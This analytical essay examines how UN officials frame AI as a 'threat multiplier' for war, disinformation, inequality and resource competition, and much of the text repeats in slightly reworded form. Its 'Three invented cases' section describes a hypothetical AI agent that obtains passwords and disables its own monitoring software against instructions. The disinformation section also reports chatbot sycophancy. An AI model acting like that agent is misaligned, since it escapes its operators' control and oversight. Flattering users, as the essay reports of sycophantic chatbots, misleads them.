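# How the United Nations frames AI as an amplifier of global crises

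## What the UN means when it says AI makes crises worse

The United Nations (UN) has regularly debated artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023. When António Guterres, Secretary-General since 2017, speaks about the dangers of AI, he mostly says that it worsens problems older than today's AI, including war, political lies, inequality, and competition for energy and water. In this sense AI is an amplifier, or "threat multiplier", which makes an existing danger more likely, faster, wider or harder to manage without being its original cause. A standalone risk, by contrast, is a danger that AI would pose even if no other crisis were under way.

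"Amplifier" is a label for a pattern in what UN officials and advisers say. They do use the verb; for example, Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that new military capabilities can "amplify risks" in cyberspace, outer space and the life sciences, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But neither he nor the expert bodies have adopted the word as official doctrine, and some of their warnings do not fit it.

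### Who speaks for the UN

The Secretary-General is the most outspoken voice but has little formal power. He can address the Security Council, convene experts and propose new institutions, but he cannot commit governments to anything. The United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), his programme for reforming the organisation, acknowledges this by leaving member states to agree which shared problems need better governance. The position also comes from an office whose holder is about to change. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Security Council had not agreed on a successor, with a deadline of 31 December.

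Member states take collective positions through resolutions. The General Assembly, where every state has one vote, adopted several on AI in 2024. Resolution 78/265 covers safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, 78/311 covers help for countries that lack AI capacity, and 79/239 covers AI in the military domain. These resolutions carry political weight but are not legally binding.

Secretary-General Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months from October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), reflects what its members called a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. In *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*,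 Guterres fully supported the report's recommendations. He thereby endorsed the institutions it proposed, but not necessarily every judgement it made about risk.

The other group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has stronger official standing because the General Assembly itself established it in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts are tasked with giving all countries the same evidence to work from, but they do not make policy.

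### From climate change to AI

The phrase "threat multiplier" comes from American military thinking about climate. In 2006 the CNA Corporation, a US research organisation, brought together eleven retired generals and admirals to study how climate change would affect security. *Climate Change as a "Threat Multiplier"* (Goodman and Baudu, 2023) recounts that this board coined the term in 2007 under Sherri Goodman's leadership. The idea is that a drought rarely starts a war by itself, but makes war more likely in a country that already has a weak government, scarce food and old grievances. *It's Time We Think beyond "Threat Multiplier" to Address Climate and Security* (Busby, 2020) describes the phrase as a shorthand that protected its users from a charge of determinism, the view that climate change causes violence on its own.

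The generals thought climate change did more than multiply threats. In the list of their findings published by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, the first is that climate change poses a serious threat to American national security, and the second is that it acts as a threat multiplier. The UN took up that phrase in a 2009 report on climate and security. Two years later Ban Ki-moon, Guterres's predecessor, told the Security Council that climate change exacerbates threats to peace and is also such a threat itself, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Statement, Says 'Contextual Information' on Possible Security Implications*. So there is a precedent for describing one danger as both a threat and a multiplier of other threats.

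In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres extended the idea from one danger to all of them. He started from a declaration by member states that their challenges are interconnected, and his main example was COVID-19. He wrote that the pandemic had exacerbated inequalities and amplified people's disenchantment with institutions. It had also killed millions of people, and the UN treated it as both an amplifier and a disaster in its own right.

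AI had a small part in the 2021 text. Guterres suggested that a future digital agreement could promote regulation to keep AI in line with shared global values. In a passage on extreme risks, he wrote that the next event might be a pandemic, a war, a biological attack, or perhaps technological developments "gone awry" without effective rules. The passage does not name AI, but it plainly allows that a technology could itself be the disaster. He also proposed a regular report on global risks, which was the origin of the UN's later Global Risk Reports.

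Two years later, Guterres described how crises compound in a UN policy brief, *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). He defined a complex global shock as an event that severely disrupts life for a significant share of the world's population and has secondary effects across several sectors. His two examples were the pandemic and the 2022 cost-of-living crisis, in which food, energy and finance problems worsened one another. He wrote that simultaneous shocks can also interact, and each can then grow in scale and severity. He asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene an "Emergency Platform" when a complex global shock occurs. The platform would be a set of protocols for quickly bringing together governments, banks, companies and UN agencies. It would have no permanent staff or building and would work the same way for any type of crisis.

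The brief's written list of seven kinds of possible shock includes large-scale disruption in cyberspace and a major event in outer space, but not AI. It names technology in general among the reasons why shocks of every kind will probably become more frequent. This is nearly the same amplifier idea that Guterres applied to AI when he addressed the Security Council four months later.

### The speech of July 2023

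The Security Council, the UN body responsible for international peace and security, held its first debate on AI on 18 July 2023. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) warned that terrorists, criminals and states could use AI to cause death and destruction on a horrific scale. He said attackers were already using it against critical infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping and humanitarian operations. He also said generative AI, which produces text, images and sound on request, could be a turning point for disinformation and hate speech, and he found the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology deeply alarming. He cited the High Commissioner for Human Rights, who had expressed alarm at evidence that AI can amplify bias, discrimination and surveillance.

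Most of these harms existed before AI, which is a new tool for causing them. Two of Guterres's remarks fit this pattern less well. He called malfunctioning AI systems "another huge area of concern" and warned that some systems could create security risks by accident. A system can malfunction even in a country without a war, an election or a shortage.

He then gave his gravest warning, which he attributed to AI's "creators themselves". They had warned, he said, of much bigger risks ahead, potentially catastrophic and even existential, meaning that they could threaten humanity's survival. He did not say how likely he thought this was, but he still treated the warning as a reason to act. In the next sentence he said that failing to act on these risks would be a dereliction of duty to present and future generations. Later he said that the UN Charter gives the organisation a mandate to reduce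 long-term global risks, and that AI poses "just such a risk".

According to the official record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), the next speaker was Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He said the threat comes from misuse and unpredictability, and that the small number of companies building the systems makes it worse. He compared developers to people who build engines without understanding combustion. He never used the word "existential", and his warning was milder than the AI makers' most extreme one, which a diplomat had relayed to the Council.

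### Sorting risks by who gets hurt

A year later, the Advisory Body had to decide how to classify AI's risks. It considered a complete and permanent list "a fool's errand" because the technology and its uses change too fast, and proposed starting with the people and systems that AI could harm. Policymakers would then ask who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable before asking what type of risk it is.

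Their classification has four headings:

- **Individuals:** dignity, physical and mental health, life opportunities such as jobs and housing, and other human rights.
- **Politics and society:** discrimination against groups, national and international security, elections, reliable information and trust in institutions.
- **Economy:** concentration of power, dependence on foreign technology, unequal opportunities, financial stability, and both overuse and underuse of AI.
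- **Environment:** excessive consumption of energy, water and materials.

Listing risks by vulnerable group has advantages for an organisation with 193 members, because the groups at risk differ more between Geneva and Lagos than the technical failures do. When the Advisory Body asked AI experts whom they particularly feared for, 46 of the 188 who gave a meaningful answer named the global South, roughly the world's poorer countries, and 43 named marginalised communities. The approach also counts "underuse of AI" as a risk, since people who never get a useful medical tool lose out too.

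Grouping risks by who is most exposed obscures their causes. Autonomous weapons appear under individuals and again under politics and society, because they threaten both, but nothing in the scheme shows that the cause is the same. More seriously, no entry covers loss of control, in which an AI system acts on its own and people have no dependable way to steer it, keep it within limits or shut it down. The nearest phrase, "loss of human autonomy", concerns people whom AI manipulates or monitors. A danger that threatens everyone is hard to place in such a scheme. The Advisory Body knew of the problem and wrote elsewhere in the report that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs. It presented this as a reason for global governance but did not list it among the vulnerabilities.

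Their expert poll supported this view. In May 2024, 348 specialists from 68 countries rated how concerned they were that various harms would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. Damage to reliable information worried 78 per cent, use in armed conflict by states 75 per cent, and inequality of wealth and power 74 per cent. Unintended harms, meaning autonomous actions by AI systems and unplanned interactions among them, were the only category that worried fewer than half. Because the poll covered only 18 months, it is weak evidence of what these experts expected in the longer run. Some respondents were still expecting AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction, to be deployed in 2025.

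### Three invented cases

To tell whether AI is amplifying another crisis or is a standalone risk, one can check whether the danger remains without the other crisis, and then whether it remains with that crisis but without AI.

Suppose two armed groups are arguing over who broke a ceasefire. Someone circulates an AI-generated recording in which a commander orders an attack, and fighting resumes. Almost everyone would call this amplification, because AI worsened a dispute that already existed. The recording would not have restarted the fighting without that dispute. Someone could also have forged a recording without AI, though a convincing fake would have taken longer to make.

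Suppose a shipping company in a peaceful, prosperous country gives an AI agent the job of cutting costs and forbids it to touch the security settings. The agent obtains passwords, switches off the software that monitors it and carries on. This is misalignment, the pursuit of goals that the developers or users did not intend, and if staff cannot stop the agent it is also loss of control. The risk is standalone because there was no existing crisis for the AI to worsen, and without the AI there would be no harm. The damage here is brief and limited to one company, since "standalone" describes only where a danger comes from. Whether the danger could be large needs a separate argument.

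The agent did exploit something that already existed, such as poor computer security or a commercial rush to deploy, as a defender of the amplifier view might point out. But exploiting an existing weakness doesn't make something merely an amplifier of it. Viruses exploit crowded housing and weak hospitals, and we don't usually regard a pandemic as merely an amplifier of bad housing.

The third case is harder to classify. Two hostile nuclear states watch each other's missiles, and one of them relies on an AI warning system. The system mistakes a harmless radar signal for a launch, and the generals have minutes to decide how to respond. If the states were not hostile and nuclear-armed, the error would be a routine technical fault. AI is an amplifier here by the definition above, since the danger of nuclear war existed without it. But AI did create the false alarm, which might be the more immediate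 cause if a war followed.

I don't expect the definitions to settle this case, but policy may not need them to, since arms control addresses the old danger and rigorous testing the new fault.

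## What the UN means when it says AI makes crises worse

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been a regular subject of debate at the United Nations (UN) since 2023. When António Guterres, Secretary-General since 2017, discusses its dangers, he mostly describes how it worsens existing ones, such as war, political lies, inequality and competition for energy and water. In his account, AI is an amplifier, or "threat multiplier", meaning that it makes an existing danger more likely, faster, more widespread or harder to manage without being its original cause. A standalone risk is a danger that AI would pose even if no other crisis were under way.

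"Amplifier" is a label for a pattern in what UN officials and advisers say. They use the verb "amplify" themselves. On 24 November 2026, Guterres told the Security Council that AI's military capabilities can amplify risks in cyberspace, outer space and the life sciences, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But neither he nor the expert bodies have adopted the word as official doctrine, and some of their warnings do not fit it.

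### Who speaks for the UN

The Secretary-General is the most vocal UN figure on this issue but has little formal power. He can address the Security Council, convene experts and propose new institutions, but he cannot commit governments to anything. He conceded this in the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), his programme for reforming the organisation, which left member states to agree which shared problems need better governance. He is also about to leave office. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Security Council had not settled on a successor and faced a deadline of 31 December.

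Member states take joint positions through resolutions. The General Assembly, where every state has one vote, adopted several on AI in 2024. Resolution 78/265 covered safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, 78/311 covered cooperation to build AI capacity, and 79/239 covered AI in the military domain. These resolutions carry political weight but create no legal duties.

Guterres also has expert advice from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which he convened for twelve months from October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), rests on what they called a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. Guterres gave full support to its recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence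 Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*. He thereby endorsed the institutions the report proposed, but not necessarily every judgement it makes about risk.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a stronger mandate because the General Assembly established it, in August 2025. Its 40 experts are meant to give all countries the same evidence, and they do not make policy.

### From climate change to AI

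The phrase "threat multiplier" comes from American military thinking about climate. In 2006 the CNA Corporation, a US research organisation, brought together eleven retired generals and admirals to study how climate change would affect security. Goodman and Baudu (2023) recount in *Climate Change as a "Threat Multiplier"* that this board, which Sherri Goodman led, coined the term in 2007. The idea is that a drought rarely starts a war by itself, but makes war more likely in a country that already has a weak government, scarce food and old grievances. The political scientist Josh Busby (2020), in *It's Time We Think beyond "Threat Multiplier" to Address Climate and Security*, describes the phrase as a shorthand that protected its users from a charge of determinism, the view that climate change causes violence on its own.

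The officers thought climate change was a threat in itself as well as a multiplier of other threats. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, published a list of their findings. The first is that climate change poses a serious threat to American national security, and the second is that it multiplies threats. The UN took up the phrase "threat multiplier" in a 2009 report on climate and security. Two years later Ban Ki-moon, Guterres's predecessor, told the Security Council that climate change both exacerbates threats to peace and is itself a threat to peace, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Statement, Says 'Contextual Information' on Possible Security Implications*. So there is a precedent for describing one danger in both ways.

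In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres extended the idea from one danger to all of them. He started from a declaration in which member states had agreed that their challenges are interconnected, and his main example was COVID-19. He wrote that the pandemic had worsened inequalities and amplified people's disenchantment with institutions. It had also killed millions of people, and Guterres treated it as a disaster in its own right as well as an amplifier.

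AI had a small part in the 2021 text. Guterres suggested that a future digital agreement could promote regulation to keep AI in line with shared global values. In a passage on extreme risks, he wrote that the next event might be a pandemic, a war, a biological attack, or technological developments "gone awry" without effective rules. He did not name AI there, but the passage plainly allows for a technology that is itself the disaster. He also proposed a regular report on global risks, which led to the UN's later Global Risk Reports.

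Two years later, Guterres explained how crises worsen one another in a policy brief, *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). The brief defines a complex global shock as an event that severely disrupts life for a significant share of the world's population and has secondary effects across several sectors. Its two examples are the pandemic and the cost-of-living crisis of 2022, in which problems in food, energy and finance worsened one another. Separate shocks can also happen at once and interact, and each can then grow in scale and severity. Guterres asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene an "Emergency Platform" when a complex global shock occurs, using a set of protocols to bring governments, banks, companies and UN agencies together quickly. The platform would not be a permanent body, and it would work for any type of crisis.

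The brief's written list of seven kinds of possible shock includes large-scale disruption in cyberspace and a major event in outer space, but not AI. Technology in general appears earlier, among the reasons why shocks of every kind will probably become more frequent. The brief was thus already treating technology largely as an amplifier of crises four months before Guterres spoke about AI to the Security Council.

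### The speech of July 2023

The Security Council, the UN body responsible for international peace and security, held its first debate on AI on 18 July 2023. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) warned that terrorists, criminals and states could use AI to cause death and destruction on a horrific scale. He said that attackers were already using it against critical infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping and humanitarian operations, and that generative AI, which produces text, images and sound on request, could be a defining moment for disinformation and hate speech. He found the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology deeply alarming. He also cited the High Commissioner for Human Rights, who had expressed alarm at evidence of bias, discrimination and surveillance involving AI.

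Most of these harms existed before AI, which is a new tool for causing them. Two of Guterres's remarks fit this pattern less well, because an AI system can malfunction in a country with no war, election or shortage. He called malfunctioning AI systems "another huge area of concern" and warned that some systems could create security risks by accident.

He said AI's "creators themselves" had warned of much bigger risks ahead, potentially catastrophic and even existential, meaning that they could threaten humanity's survival. This was his gravest warning, and although he attributed it to others and did not say how likely he thought it was, he accepted a duty to act on it. In the next sentence he said that failing to act on these risks would be a dereliction of duty to present and future generations. Later he said that the UN Charter gives the organisation a mandate to reduce long-term global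 risks, and that AI poses "just such a risk".

The next speaker was one of those creators, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he traced the threat to misuse and unpredictability, made worse by the small number of companies building the systems. He compared developers to people who build engines without understanding combustion. Clark never used the word "existential", and his warning was milder than the most extreme one from AI's makers, which the Council heard from a diplomat.

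### Sorting risks by who gets hurt

A year later the Advisory Body had to put AI's risks in some order. Its members thought a complete and permanent list "a fool's errand", because the technology and its uses change too fast. They proposed to begin with the people and systems that AI could harm. A policymaker who thinks this way asks who is at risk, where, and who should answer for it, instead of stopping at what type of risk it is. Their classification has four headings:

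- Individuals: dignity, physical and mental health, life opportunities such as jobs and housing, and other human rights.
- Politics and society: discrimination against groups, national and international security, elections, reliable information, trust in institutions.
- Economy: concentration of power, technological dependency, unequal opportunities, financial stability, and both overuse and underuse of AI.
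- Environment: excessive consumption of energy, water and materials.

Listing AI's risks by who is vulnerable is useful to an organisation with 193 member states, because vulnerable groups vary more between countries than technical failures do. When the Advisory Body asked AI experts who they were particularly worried about, 46 of the 188 who gave a meaningful answer named the global South (roughly, the world's poorer countries) and 43 named marginalised communities. The approach also counts "underuse of AI" as a risk, since people miss out when they never get a useful medical tool.

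Grouping risks by who is most exposed obscures their causes. Autonomous weapons appear under individuals and again under politics and society, because they threaten both, but the scheme does not show that the cause is the same. More seriously, no entry covers loss of control, which means that people have no dependable way to steer an AI system that acts on its own, keep it within limits or shut it down. The nearest phrase is "loss of human autonomy", which is listed with examples such as manipulation and surveillance. A danger that threatens everyone is hard to place in a scheme organized this way. Elsewhere in the report, the Advisory Body wrote that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs, but it offered this as a reason for global governance and did not list it among the vulnerabilities.

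Their expert poll supported this. In May 2024, 348 specialists from 68 countries rated how concerned they were that various harms would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. Damage to reliable information worried 78 per cent, states' use of AI in armed conflict 75 per cent, and inequality of wealth and power 74 per cent. Only unintended harms, meaning autonomous actions by AI systems and unplanned interactions among them, worried fewer than half. The poll is poor evidence of what these experts expected in the longer run, because it covered only 18 months and some respondents were still waiting for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction.

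### Three invented cases

Two questions help distinguish an amplifier from a standalone risk. The first is whether the danger would remain without the other crisis, and the second is whether it would remain with that crisis but without AI.

Suppose two armed groups are arguing over who broke a ceasefire. Someone circulates an AI-generated recording of a commander ordering an attack, and fighting resumes. Almost everyone would call this amplification, because the dispute already existed and the recording would not have led to fighting without it. Someone could have forged a recording without AI, but a convincing fake would have taken longer to make.

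Suppose a shipping company in a peaceful, prosperous country tells an AI agent to cut costs but not to change the security settings. The agent obtains passwords, switches off the software that monitors it and keeps cutting costs. This is misalignment, the pursuit of goals that the developers or users did not intend, and if staff cannot stop the agent, it is also loss of control. No existing crisis contributes to the harm, and there would be no harm without the AI. The risk is therefore standalone, even if the damage is minor and limited to one company. "Standalone" describes only where a danger comes from, so showing that the danger could be large takes a further argument.

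The agent did exploit existing problems, such as poor computer security or a commercial rush to deploy, as a defender of the amplifier view might point out. But this does not make the agent merely an amplifier. Viruses exploit crowded housing and weak hospitals, and nobody concludes that a pandemic is merely an amplifier of bad housing.

The third case is harder to classify. Two hostile nuclear states monitor each other's missiles, and one relies on an AI warning system. The system mistakes a harmless radar signal for a launch, and the generals have minutes to decide how to respond. The error is dangerous only because the states are hostile and have nuclear weapons. The danger of nuclear war would exist without the AI, so by the definition above AI is an amplifier here. But the AI did create the false alarm, which might be the cause that matters on the day itself.

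Policymakers may not need to decide whether AI amplifies an old danger or creates a new one. Arms control addresses the old danger, and rigorous testing the new faults. Guterres's demand partly covers both. Xinhua reported that in November 2026 he called integrating AI into nuclear command a recipe for catastrophe and insisted that only humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

### The argument, reconstructed

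No UN official has set out the amplifier view as a formal argument. A reconstruction from the texts has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Crises are connected, so that trouble in one makes others worse.
2. AI adds speed, scale and reach to harms that already exist.
3. Institutions adapt more slowly than AI develops.
4. AI adds no major danger of its own.

Therefore, governments should govern AI as part of managing global crises.

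Guterres asserted the first premise in *Our Common Agenda* and again in the brief on global shocks. He has repeated the second in speeches since 2023. *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (Mishra, 2025), an article from the UN's news service, says that without guardrails, AI risks fuelling conflict, disinformation and instability. By November 2026 Guterres was telling the Council that AI had turbocharged the spread of falsehoods, and that its demand for minerals, energy and water was already inflaming tensions between countries.

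The third premise has the widest support. The Advisory Body described a "global governance deficit" and found that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. According to the UN record, Guterres told the Security Council in December 2024 that AI's growth "is outpacing our ability to govern it".

The argument needs the fourth premise, but none of these texts states it. The first three premises show that crisis managers must reckon with AI, but not that crisis management is enough. Several UN texts also point against the fourth premise, starting with the 2021 passage on technology gone awry and the existential warning of 2023. The United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General* reports that speakers at a Council debate in September 2025 said misuse or weaponization of AI could pose an existential threat.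 That is weaker evidence, because misuse needs a human with a motive, and a defender of the argument could count it under the second premise. The Scientific Panel has since examined loss of control directly.

Guterres has not acted as if he believed the fourth premise either. In 2023 he welcomed calls for a new UN body for AI, modelled on agencies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked member states for a multilateral framework on AI risks within a year. He also wanted credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems. The Emergency Platform, as he designed it, could bring governments together after an AI system caused a global shock, but it has no means of testing the system beforehand.

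## How AI is said to worsen inequality, disinformation, conflict and climate change

The evidence is most directly relevant to the claim that AI adds speed, scale and reach to existing harms. Guterres presented a full version of this claim to the Security Council on 24 November 2026. According to Xinhua, he named three risks that unregulated AI poses to peace: its use on the battlefield, the spread of falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race between companies and between states. He included inequality and environmental harm in the third risk, since the race concentrates power in a few hands and consumes energy, water and minerals. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others, and how forcefully Guterres states a claim is a poor indication of how well the evidence supports it.

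### Inequality

The UN's reasoning starts with the cost of building the most capable AI systems. Few organisations can pay for the chips, data and engineers, and those that can are based in a few countries. They decide which languages their systems handle well, what the systems refuse to do, and who may use them. Everyone else rents access, and the profits go to the owners. Countries that don't build these systems also have little say over the rules, so they can do little to change this arrangement.

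The concentration of AI in a few countries and companies is hard to dispute. According to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15 per cent and the rest of the world has 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35 and the rest of the world produced 13. Private firms made 91 per cent of these models. Some parts of the supply chain are even more concentrated. ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, TSMC, which makes the chips, and NVIDIA, which designs them, each hold 80 per cent or more of their markets.

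It is harder to show that this concentration makes people's lives more unequal. The best-known evidence is about jobs, and it conflicts. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Scientific Panel interpreted these results as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only the youngest workers, which could explain part of the difference. Both countries are also rich, and the Panel conceded that studies of AI's economic effects disproportionately cover advanced economies, large firms and formal work. This leaves a gap in the evidence for a claim about the global South.

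Guterres had asked for common rules on these issues in May 2023, in the policy brief *A Global Digital Compact*. It treated unequal access to digital technology as a gap that would widen unless governments acted. Member states adopted a compact of that name in September 2024. That month, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI reported that seven of the UN's 193 member states were party to all seven of the AI governance initiatives it sampled, while 118 were party to none.

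UN officials like to cite this statistic, but half of it is close to meaningless. The seven countries that took part in all seven initiatives are the members of the G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. One of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so no other country could have taken part in all seven.

The figure of 118 countries is more informative. It includes 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of 23 in eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the western group. But it measures exclusion from groups where rich countries talk to one another, because the Advisory Body left the UN's own instruments out of its sample. If it had included the two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024, which passed without a vote, hardly any country would have scored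 zero.

The figure of 118 countries is also dated. The Scientific Panel repeated it in 2026, citing the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, for the statement that this many countries are not engaged in major discussions of AI governance. Because the total is the same as two years earlier, it is probably the old count. Since then, the UN has held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, where every member state has a seat. The Panel also cites UNCTAD for the figure that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, which is perhaps more telling because it doesn't depend on which forums are counted.

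AI can improve life in poor countries and still widen the gap between them and rich ones if it helps most where institutions already work. The Panel found measurable benefits mainly where clinics and follow-up care were already in place. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, but the programme depended on an existing care network to treat the people it identified. An optimist could argue that the poor may gain most from AI, because a cheap diagnostic tool is worth more where doctors are scarce, and that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, but a quarter of the world's population is still offline.

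"Amplifier" fits that widening gap in income and services. It is less apt for the concentration of power over AI, which comes from the technology's own economics. Even if 193 countries were equally rich, training a leading model would cost so much, and pay off so well at scale, that a few of them would probably end up with the best systems. Guterres has said something similar. *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) reports that he told the General Assembly in September that territory, industry and finance had historically shaped the balance of power, and that the new power of data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly determines it.

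### Disinformation

Guterres's policy brief *Information Integrity on Digital Platforms* came out in June 2023, at the height of public alarm about chatbots, but it was mostly about social media. The brief defines information integrity as the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information, and Guterres proposed a voluntary code of conduct for governments and platforms to protect it. At the launch he warned that generative AI must not distract people from the damage that digital technology was already doing. This is a clear example of the amplifier view, because it treats AI as the newest addition to an existing problem.

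By November 2026 he was describing a longer causal chain, in which AI makes falsehoods cheap to produce and easy to target, people can no longer tell real material from fabricated, and they stop trusting institutions. Parties who cannot agree on what is real then cannot agree on peace. The Scientific Panel added another mechanism, the liar's dividend, in which a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because everybody knows that convincing fakes exist. Software that detects fakes does not fully solve this problem, because the lie works even when no fake has been made.

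The best experiments concern persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* in 2025, measured how far the opinions of nearly 77,000 people moved when they discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The Scientific Panel reported that further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and that instructions about how to argue could add 27 per cent. It also reported that between 15 and 40 per cent of the claims made by such optimised models were probably misinformation, but that false claims persuaded people as well as true ones.

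These percentages are relative. If a conversation with an ordinary model moves someone's opinion by six points on a scale of a hundred, a model that is 51 per cent more persuasive moves it by about nine. That could decide a close election if it reached enough voters and lasted until they voted. But the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a machine, and a propagandist would have to find people willing to do the same.

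In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that people who want falsehoods already find plenty and most people see few, so producing a thousand times more need not change what anyone reads. In their view, better quality would also add little, because crude fakes and misleading captions already work on those inclined to believe them. They also doubted that tailoring messages to individuals would make much difference. Later experiments partly support this view, since Hackenburg's team found that personalisation mattered less than training and prompting.

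Their argument about supply applies well to fake articles and videos that compete for attention in a feed, but less well to chatbots, which many people now consult by choice. A slanted answer from a trusted assistant does not have to compete with anything. Nobody has yet shown how often such answers change political opinions outside experiments. The Scientific Panel wrote of documented cases in which AI-generated deepfakes heavily influenced elections. That is a strong claim, because establishing it requires knowing how people would have voted otherwise, which the existence of a deepfake does not show.

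The last step in Guterres's argument, that falsehoods lead to failed peace talks, has the least support. Enemies have often made peace without agreeing on what happened. Colombia's government and the FARC guerrillas signed an agreement in 2016 that left much of the history of their war to a truth commission, which reported six years later. But negotiators do need to agree on a few current facts, and a forged recording could destroy that consensus. The claim is therefore plausible in the narrower case of ceasefires that depend on quick verification.

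The word "amplifier" fits forged recordings and automated propaganda well, because a person with a motive is using a better tool. It fits poorly for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and confirm what they already believe, because nobody intends to deceive and there need be no political crisis to worsen. Sycophancy arises because people prefer answers that agree with them and developers train models on those preferences. The Scientific Panel linked it to severe mental health incidents, including deaths.

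### Conflict

In the United Nations' *A New Agenda for Peace* (2023), Guterres recommended that states "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument" to prohibit certain lethal autonomous weapons (quoted by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots). These weapons select and attack targets based on sensor data instead of human input (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The prohibition would cover only those that work without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with the laws of war. Guterres repeated the 2026 deadline in an October 2023 joint appeal with the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

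The demand stems partly from concern that software can propose targets faster than soldiers can check them, which may reduce human decisions to a formality. Another concern is that armed groups, as well as states, can obtain the technology. The Advisory Body feared that military AI would lower the threshold for going to war and start new arms races. Commanders can also blame the machine when a strike kills the wrong people. Guterres told the Council in November that AI must not become "a convenient alibi" for escaping accountability.

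States have missed Guterres's 2026 target for finishing negotiations on a treaty on "killer robots". On 16 November 2026 he urged delegates from more than 120 countries in Geneva to move towards negotiating a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026) reported. Five days later they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short. Three days after the decision, Guterres again asked states to launch negotiations.

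The talks take place under a weapons convention that 128 countries have ratified. Decisions there require consensus, so one country can block an agreement that most others want. About 100 countries had pushed for negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). In Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations.

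The ICRC and many governments favour a two-tier treaty that would ban the most unacceptable autonomous weapons and limit the rest. But states still disagree about which weapons and uses belong in which tier, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. The experts drafting the text were also told not to prejudge whether it would be binding. Opponents of a treaty can argue that the laws of war already apply to every weapon. The ICRC accepts that those laws restrict autonomous weapons but says they leave some questions unanswered.

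UN sources have sometimes overstated how far AI has already changed war. In July 2026 a UN News article, republished as Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026), described killer robots as "already the norm" on the battlefield. According to ABC News, however, activists who campaign against these weapons said in November that drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflict zones but were not yet in widespread use. The activists' account is more believable because they have every reason to stress how far the weapons have spread. Guterres called today's wars proving grounds for a different technology, software that helps people choose targets, but even he introduced the claim that algorithms shape life-and-death decisions with the words "it is reported".

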